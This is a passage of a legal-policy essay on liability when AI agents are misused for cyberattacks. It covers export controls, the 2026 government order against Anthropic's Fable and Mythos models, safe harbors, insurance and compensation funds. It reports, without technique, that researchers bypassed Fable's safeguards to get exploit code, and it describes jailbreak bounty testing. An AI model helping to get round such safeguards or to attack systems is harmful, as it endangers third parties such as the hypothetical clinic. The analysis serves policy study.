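4. **Red flags.** The manufacturer looks for anything odd about the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags are a buyer who declines routine installation or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination.
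5. **Inquiry.** If there are no red flags, the manufacturer can generally believe what the buyer tells it. If there are, it has to ask what the lasers are for and check the answer.
6. **Decision.** If the answers explain the order, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the manufacturer should refuse or submit everything it knows to BIS and wait.
7. **After the sale.** The law firm Davis Polk explains that nobody may finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to. A manufacturer that learns the wholesaler has passed the lasers to a weapons program therefore can't repair them.

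### The same steps for an agent account

Now suppose that the buyer is the man who attacked the clinic, and that he has just opened an account.

| Step | Question for the laser maker | Question for the agent's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Is the laser on the control list? | Is this model unusually good at exploiting software flaws? |
| Buyer | Is the wholesaler on a government list? | Is he under sanctions, or has the provider banned him before? |
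| Use | Will the laser help to build a weapon? | Is he entering computers without their owners' permission? |
| Red flags | Why would a food wholesaler want lasers? | Why is a new customer with no known business probing a clinic's network? |
| Inquiry | Can the wholesaler explain the order? | Can he show that the clinic hired him? |
| Decision | Refuse, or ask the government? | Pause the agent, or close the account? |
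| After the sale | Should it refuse repairs? | Should it stop answering the agent's requests? |

The later steps of export control suit a hosted agent better than a laser. The agent's provider is still supplying the model when a red flag appears, while a manufacturer that has shipped its lasers can do little except refuse repairs.

The guidance is also relevant to the flag that the provider's filter raised and nobody read. BIS requires a seller to check red flags in "information that comes to your firm", which would presumably include a warning in the firm's own queue. It tells firms not to "self-blind", and warns that failing to get such information to responsible managers could count as self-blinding. Under the regulations, a reviewer who read the flag, thought a break-in very likely and did nothing would count as having knowledge. This standard is lower than California's for aiding and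 abetting, which requires actual knowledge of a specific wrong.

A flag nobody has opened may not amount to knowledge, because someone still has to be aware of a high probability of misuse. The guidance does not make failing to inquire a separate offense, but a seller who ignores a red flag risks the government later treating her as having known.

Export controls leave a bigger gap for companies that don't monitor at all. A seller must not cut off information that arrives in the normal course of business, but generally has no duty to look for more. A legislature that copied this rule for agents would have to add a duty to monitor, or the rule would favor providers that don't monitor.

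### The controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control the export of hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on common control lists and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 they added *intrusion software* to the lists, after reports that repressive governments had used European spyware against dissidents.

The text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or to defeat its protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

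Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it and sends the program to the software's maker, which may be in another country. In May 2015, BIS proposed rules that would have required licenses for many such exchanges, with a presumption of denial for tools that exploited previously unknown flaws. Google warned it might need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. Its engineers could have needed one just to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague. After hundreds of critical comments, BIS dropped the proposal.

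In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording on intrusion software from operating and communicating with it to "command and control", and exempted some tools that only deliver software updates.

The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original text. It included a new exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", License Exception ACE, which lets exporters send most of these tools to most countries without a license. The rules are stricter for some foreign governments and for buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody may use the exception if they know or have reason to know that the tool will be used on a computer system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator.

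That last condition is the most useful part of the precedent. The 2013 text controlled tools mainly by what they could do, which is the same for an attacker and a tester, whereas the exception depends on whether the target's owner has agreed. The control list itself would help less, since the Wassenaar text probably doesn't cover a general-purpose agent, which is not "specially designed" for intrusion.

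The European Union goes further for surveillance tools. Under Article 5 of its 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter must notify the authorities if it learns through its own due diligence that an unlisted cyber-surveillance item is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The authorities then decide whether the export needs a license. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. The rule is meant to protect people who never dealt with the exporter, as the clinic never dealt with the provider. But it applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it too would probably not cover a general-purpose agent.

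The value of a license also depends on the government that grants it. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a global export license and revoked it in 2016, the year after leaked documents exposed its sales to repressive governments.

### Model weights, 2025

The Biden administration applied export controls to AI models themselves in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule added *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, to the control list. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The entry covered the models trained with the most computation, except those whose weights were already public.

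Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the rescission in November 2026 and confirms that the government had never enforced the rule. The rescission also removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

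### The order against Fable and Mythos, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

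On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the government impose a license requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

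Lutnick allowed a set of trusted organizations to use Mythos again on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and inform the government of malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI received a request instead of an order, and at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

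The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Rozenshtein later argued in The Hill that export controls already work as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later tested other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order removed very little capability from attackers. It did take tools away from defenders, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*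 (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of US allies.

### Is access to a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds, one of them a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had followed that section's interagency and public notice process. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

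Lutnick's other ground was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which lets the bureau require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence organizations in China, Russia and several other countries. The bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not have expected to get a license easily. A spy agency might well want a model that is good at hacking, but Lutnick used a rule about particular intelligence services to restrict every foreigner, including Canadian office workers.

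Both grounds also depend on treating use of a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

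Commerce could reply that access might in time amount to a transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein adds that an answer could itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This second argument is stronger, but it would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on every use of the model, including translating a letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

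Congress or BIS could settle the question for the future. Under the November 2026 rule, a company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The license is still for the chips, but whether one is required depends on a service the data center provides. The requirement can also apply if the data center takes on such customers later.

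### Where the analogy breaks down

Export controls depend on something crossing a border, so they would not apply if an American in Ohio rented an agent from a California company and used it to attack a clinic in Texas. The June order would have covered a foreign student in the next apartment who did the same, though nationality is a poor guide to who will attack a clinic. A domestic version would have to depend on what customers want to do and whether they can prove who they are, as some providers' trusted-access programs already do.

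Individual licenses also suit a market with few, expensive sales. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 300 million people used an agent and only one in 10,000 needed a license, the government would receive 30,000 applications for that product alone. Few users would wait weeks for permission to do routine work. The seller's duty to inquire works better at this scale because it applies only to accounts that raise a red flag.

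A third difficulty is that model weights, unlike centrifuges, are files that governments can't count and their maker can't recall once others have downloaded them. The regulations also generally exempt published software and technology. A company that hosts its model could therefore face controls on access while a competitor that published a similar model faced none, although only the first can monitor its users and cut them off. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) describes how a former Google engineer used older and openly available models to rediscover flaws that an earlier Mythos model had found. Controls on hosted models may still slow unskilled attackers, since Uren's example involved an expert who had built special software around the models.

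Export control might prevent some attacks, but it doesn't give victims compensation or notice. A seller who breaks the rules owes penalties to the government, and the Export Control Reform Act gives the people harmed no right to sue. The clinic could try to use a violation as evidence of carelessness, but a court might object that Congress wrote the act to protect national security and foreign policy rather than private victims. The government also keeps license applications confidential, so a victim may never learn that the seller had doubts about the buyer. Anthropic promised in June to inform the government of malicious activity, but none of the three commitments that Spencer Fane lists requires it to tell the people under attack.

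## Safe harbors and who pays the victim

A provider can't know in advance what a jury will accept as reasonable care. A safe harbor reduces that uncertainty by listing precautions and protecting companies that take them from some or all liability. Export controls leave the victim's claim as they found it, but a safe harbor can take it away. How much she loses depends on five parts of the law:

- what the provider must do, such as publish a safety plan or pass an audit;
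- who checks that it has done so;
- which claims the law then blocks;
- what ends the protection, such as recklessness or an expired certificate;
- what the victim gets instead, if anything.

### From full immunity to a cap

Suppose the attack on the clinic also stops a ventilator, causing a patient $3 million in harm. The provider holds a valid safety certificate, but nobody read the flag.

Under *full immunity*, a judge would probably dismiss the patient's suit before she saw any of the provider's documents, as with suits against websites under Section 230 or gun makers under PLCAA. An *affirmative defense* is a little weaker because the provider must prove it qualified. The patient can demand evidence about the certificate and perhaps show that the provider got it by misleading the certifier. But if the certificate is sound, she loses no matter how careless the provider was about the flag.

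A *presumption of reasonable care* lets her rebut it with evidence that the company was careless, such as the unread flag. In a negligence case she already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption adds little unless the statute also demands stronger proof than usual. It also shouldn't affect a product liability claim, which doesn't depend on care.

A *cap* leaves her claim intact but limits the total the company pays. If the cap is $500 million and 1,000 patients each lose $3 million, each receives about $500,000. A cap makes little difference in a small attack, but it can mean that victims of a disaster recover only a fraction of their losses.

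### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 has taken three of these forms, or close to them. In 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney proposed that private panels designated by the state's attorney general set voluntary safety standards and certify AI systems that met them. Developers that failed to meet the standards could lose their certification, according to McNerney's office. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the benefit of certification as civil immunity, while the law firm Pillsbury called it an affirmative defense against certain claims. The certificate would have defeated the patient's claim under either description.

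The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The version the governor signed on September 9, 2026 contains no liability shield. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Companies don't have to hire one, but if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

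The patient therefore keeps her whole claim. The jury can see both the provider's audit and her evidence of the flag. California courts already let jurors hear about industry standards, so the law will probably affect trials less than it affects the market for auditors.

### The RISE Act and professional users

The federal RISE Act would give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025. The immunity would cover errors that occur when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use AI in their work. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* explains that the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system, and a model specification, which sets out how it is meant to behave. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

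Nobody certifies these documents in advance, so a court would presumably check them after a lawsuit began. A developer loses the immunity if it acts recklessly or fails to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant flaw, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. When the immunity blocks an injured person's claim against the developer, that person gets no payment in its place but can still sue the professional.

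The clinic and its patient would keep their claims because an extortionist isn't providing professional services. The bill's preemption clause, reproduced by Congress.wiki, also doesn't override state claims over conduct outside professional use. The result is less clear if a licensed engineer uses an agent to test one company's network and the agent damages a neighbor's. The neighbor wasn't the engineer's client, but the error arose from professional work, so the developer could argue that it is immune.

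PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### A shield for the largest harms

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To count as critical, a harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that occurs without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported it.

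A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a report on its tests. The bill doesn't appoint anyone to check them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, though the models would not have to pass.

The conditions also mainly cover the period before release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm, but the developer only needs to have followed it "prior to the release" of the model. A company that stopped reading flags a month after release would keep its protection unless a court found it reckless.

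The clinic's $100,000 loss is far too small to count as a critical harm. Many directed attacks would probably also fall outside the shield because a person approves the important steps. But if an unattended agent did the same thing to 10,000 clinics, and all their losses counted as property damage, the total would be $1 billion and the provider would owe the clinics nothing. If the agent had stopped at 9,900 clinics, the provider could have owed $990 million. A victim could therefore lose her claim because the same agent had hurt so many other people, and the bill provides no fund to pay her.

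Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, who gave SB 3444 a slim chance of passing, told WIRED that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The wording of such a question affects the answer, since few people would support an exemption described without its conditions. LegiList's *SB 3444* shows the bill in committee with no action after February 18. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois instead enacted a law requiring annual audits by outside parties, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

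### When a federal law displaces a state claim

Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so Congress could end the clinic's claim by *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law. The effect depends heavily on the federal statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. Federal regulators had approved the device, and the statute barred states from adding different "requirements". The US Supreme Court held that a state damages claim was such a requirement, so the patient lost. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who lost an arm after an injection keep her award against the drug maker. Regulators had approved the drug's label too, but Congress had written no similar clause for drugs.

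The main published preemption bill on AI safety is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues. It went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it targets state laws on frontier safety such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In their place, it would require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the very largest to hire licensed checkers.

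The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would leave the clinic's negligence claim intact. It would block new state obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, including ordinary negligence law. A provider might cite *Riegel* to challenge a duty that a court had created only for AI companies, but a duty to stop an attack in progress falls outside all three areas. States could probably still require notice to victims, because the bill defines incident reporting as reporting to governments.

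The checkers, however, would be almost immune from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a checker only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless assessment would not be enough, and a clinic that had lost only money could not sue the checker at all.

Other federal drafts also keep common-law claims. An earlier proposal by Obernolte and Trahan would have preserved product liability and ended its preemption after three years, according to a guide from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft has a clause preserving common law. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it as combining a duty of care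 for developers with an override of state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks knew whether victims could enforce the duty.

| Proposal | Last reported status | Would a stranger hurt by misuse keep a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version | Replaced | Not against a certified provider |
| SB 813, as enacted | Law since September 2026 | Yes |
| RISE Act | Senate committee | Yes, unless the harm arose from professional use |
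| Illinois SB 3444 | State senate committee | Usually, but not after some very large harms |
| FRONTIER Act | House committees | Yes against the provider, almost never against its checker |

Politicians have recently shown more interest in making developers pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Trahan circulated a draft "CLAIM Act", which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) suggests that more bills will follow in the new year. A broad federal liability shield looks less likely than when Lummis introduced hers.

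### Three older models

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies hesitated to sell security products because they might face ruinous lawsuits if the products failed in another attack. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002. A company submits its product to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines how well it works. If the department approves the product, the company's liability for a terrorist attack can't exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry, and victims can't get punitive damages. If the product also passes a further review, the company gets a presumption that defeats victims' claims entirely unless the company deceived the department.

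The department has approved hundreds of products and services under the act, but there is little evidence of how well its protection works in court. The protection begins only when the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an attack to be terrorism, and no Secretary is publicly known to have done so under the act. The closest case followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, sued more than a thousand victims, seeking a ruling that it owed them nothing because the festival's security contractor had approval under the act. After a public outcry, MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, and no court decided whether the act protected it.

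Under the SAFETY Act, the government reviews the product and the seller must carry insurance. The AI proposals lack both requirements. But the Act protects products meant to stop attackers, whereas an agent may be the attacker's tool. Approval also covers a particular product and can end if the seller changes it significantly, so a provider that updates its model every few weeks would need a much faster review.

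Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, doesn't require businesses to have their security programs approved. A business that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defense to tort claims over its security if it maintained a written program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The court decides whether the program conformed. When the standard changes, the business has a year to update its program. A small clinic can qualify with a less extensive program than a large hospital would need.

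Utah and Iowa passed similar laws, while Connecticut protects qualifying businesses only from punitive damages. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader bill in 2024, arguing that it could leave people's data less secure. Published decisions applying Ohio's defense are very hard to find, and little evidence shows whether Ohio firms became more secure. Such a law could make the provider a more important defendant for the clinic's patients, who might no longer be able to sue the clinic.

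The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the only one of the three built around paying victims. Private companies would not build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, so Congress capped their liability and required them to fund compensation up to the cap. Each plant site now carries about $500 million in insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, the companies must waive defenses based on fault, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it hasn't committed to any particular amount.

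The system worked reasonably well after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers opened an office nearby and began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, a small part of what was available, so the act has never had to cover the kind of disaster Congress had in mind. Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies don't insure against the worst losses. Still, the victims of a $1 billion accident should recover their losses in full under Price-Anderson, while they could get nothing under Illinois SB 3444.

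### Arguments for a shield

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House, made a detailed case for certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, the government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over misuse by customers. Ball thinks expert bodies can revise standards faster than courts or legislatures can, and that companies would accept oversight in return for certainty. Sen. Cynthia Lummis likewise promises "predictable standards that encourage safer AI development" in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025).

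Legal certainty is valuable to a company that would otherwise turn away honest security testers for fear of one lawsuit, but a rule can provide it without blocking every claim against a certified company. A legislature could say, for example, that a provider isn't negligent if a person reviews every serious flag within four hours. The clinic would then lose its negligence claim only if the provider had done these prompt reviews, which are what would have helped the clinic.

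The case for giving developers immunity in exchange for disclosure is weaker. Victims do need to know what safeguards a company had, and the RISE Act would make developers publish their specifications. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require disclosure without granting immunity, so a legislature can require it without taking away the victim's claim.

Companies also want one standard instead of fifty. The software industry group BSA argued in August that SB 813 could move California away from international standards, even though AI companies work across borders. That is a sensible objection to fifty kinds of audit, but meeting it doesn't require ending tort claims. The FRONTIER Act would make audit rules uniform and still leave ordinary negligence law in place.

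### Weak standards and friendly checkers

A safe harbor can make today's precautions the most that the law requires. The owner of the tugs without radios in *The T.J. Hooper* might have won under a safe harbor based on industry practice. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* similarly warns against fixing expectations too early. Ohio's one-year deadline partly addresses this problem, but AI agents can change a lot in a year. A better safe harbor would expire after a few months and exclude dangers that the company has learned about since its last audit, including the unread flag.

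Checkers may also compete to be lenient if the companies they check choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

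SB 813 forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on their findings, but a company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's license and the companies it had certified would lose their protection, which would give companies a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency. This threat is credible only if officials are willing to expose several major companies to lawsuits at once. Assigning auditors at random seems safer. Letting victims sue careless auditors also seems safer, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent such lawsuits.

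The most basic objection is that the victim loses a claim without having agreed to the bargain. Wisor told WIRED that there is "no reason existing AI companies should be facing reduced liability". Defenders can reply that many victims would recover nothing anyway, because of the economic loss rule or the difficulty of proving causation. That is true of the clinic, so a reasonable trade could cap the provider's liability and give the clinic a modest payment it doesn't have to sue for, but none of the AI shields described above offers this.

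The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a model bill that would expand developers' liability rather than limit it. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without proof of a defect. Victims of a disaster would have a much stronger claim, but they would get no money if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

### Insurance that must pay

Compulsory insurance addresses that problem. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version of the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to insure against them. Trout expects insurers to monitor the companies and press for better precautions, as nuclear insurers do when they inspect plants. But insurers know much less about AI than about reactors,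 for which they have decades of records. A new agent may have abilities whose risks no insurer has priced.

Some insurers are withdrawing instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their AI coverage, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. A few specialist insurers have begun to sell AI coverage, usually with modest limits.

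These exclusions may hurt victims most when the defendant is a small deployer. A large provider can pay for the clinic's loss out of revenue, but a ten-person company may have only its insurance to pay with. Requiring such companies to carry coverage would not help much if no insurer would sell it. The government might then have to provide the coverage itself or agree to cover the largest losses, as the United States did for nuclear plants in 1957.

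The clinic may have its own cyber insurance, which can pay for a ransom, repairs and lost income without proof that anybody was careless. But since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. An insurer that pays the clinic can usually take over its claim and sue the provider. Insurers have the money and technical staff to try to obtain the logs, so they could become more serious opponents for providers than the victims are. A safe harbor that blocks the clinic's claim also blocks the insurer's, and clinics then pay for the attacks through their premiums.

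### A fund for victims of untraceable attackers

For ordinary attacks, compensation for road accidents is a closer model than compensation for reactor accidents. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Motor insurers fund it through a levy, so motorists in general bear the cost. A similar fund for agents could pay the clinic even if nobody identified the extortionist. Suppose 1,000 clinics a year each lose $100,000 and providers together earn $100 billion a year. A levy of 0.1 percent of those earnings would cover the losses, before administrative costs.

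Congress has also combined funds with limits on lawsuits. The fund for victims of September 11 paid about $7 billion, and nearly all the eligible families of the dead chose it over suing the airlines. Since 1988 a tax on vaccines has paid for a program that compensates people with certain injuries, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. In exchange, most of them must go through the program before they can sue the manufacturer.

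A fund for agent attacks would avoid the economic loss rule if its statute covered ransom payments and repairs. The clinic also wouldn't have to prove what the attacker would have done without this provider's agent. The fund would need the power to demand providers' logs so that it could confirm an agent took part, and it would have to check for fraud.

The main drawback of a flat levy is that it charges a careful provider as much as a careless one of the same size. The fund could raise a company's levy after repeated attacks, or it could pay the clinic promptly and then sue the provider that ignored the flag. The right to sue would still give providers a reason to read their flags. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025), which deals with agents, also favors studying how to combine different approaches.

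## How each duty would shape safeguards

Legal rules determine who pays after an attack and influence which safeguards a provider builds beforehand. A safeguard can reduce a provider's liability under one rule and increase it under another.

| Safeguard | Rule that rewards it | Rule that discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Negligence, and product liability for a missing safer design | Full immunity, because the provider pays nothing if it leaves them out |
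| Account monitoring | Liability for what the provider should have known | Liability only for what it knew |
| Identity checks and tiered access | A duty to check buyers, as in export control | Negligent entrustment, if the checks give the provider more reason to know that a customer is dangerous |
| Limits on agents' actions | Negligence and product liability | A rule that excuses the provider whenever the user approved the action |
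| Logs | A presumption against companies that lack them | Making victims prove causation without them |
| Channel for victims' complaints | A duty to provide one | A duty to act only on complaints that reach the provider |
| Notice to victims | Penalties for silence | Liability to victims who would otherwise never know whom to sue |

### What filters cost

A filter is usually a second AI system that reads users' requests and the model's answers. It uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless work. Anthropic has measured both effects for filters that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the filters added 23.7 percent to the computing power the model needed and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests it refused. By January 2026, a redesigned version added about 1 percent to the computing power needed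 and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

If filters against cyberattacks were that cheap and accurate, a provider that left them out would almost certainly be negligent under the Hand formula, which compares a precaution's burden with the loss it avoids. But attackers and defenders make similar requests, so these filters make more mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the categories in which its filters had the fewest false alarms in September 2026, and cybersecurity isn't among them. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before the model starts answering, so it bears a little of the cost of its mistakes.

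### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a filter detected such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user was told. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filters and went to vetted partners, many of whom had been using an earlier version since April.

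The filters sent work to the weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some of those sessions were presumably dangerous, and a session can contain many requests, so that figure is not the share of harmless requests blocked. Anthropic admitted that the filters also caught harmless work. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

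Outside testers found the filters hard to defeat. Participants in a bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. Another tester tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short test, and within days Amazon's researchers had found the more limited bypass that led to the government's export order. Good test results are evidence that a provider took care, but a provider that relied on them and stopped watching for attacks could still be negligent.

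Anthropic loosened some restrictions in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, explains that any user may look for flaws in source code, while the filters still block riskier work. These filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still triggered more often than those on the less capable Opus 5. Business customers can also use Claude Security, which runs on the more permissive Mythos 5.1 but only scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives defenders some of the stronger model's skill without an agent they could send into somebody else's network.

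If a competitor sold an equally capable agent without filters, a victim suing that competitor for product liability could cite Fable as a safer design that was already on the market.

### OpenAI's vetted customers

OpenAI's program for security work depends more on who the customer is. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for customers who gave more proof that they were defenders. Applicants from companies describe their organization and intended work, declare that the information is true and show government ID.

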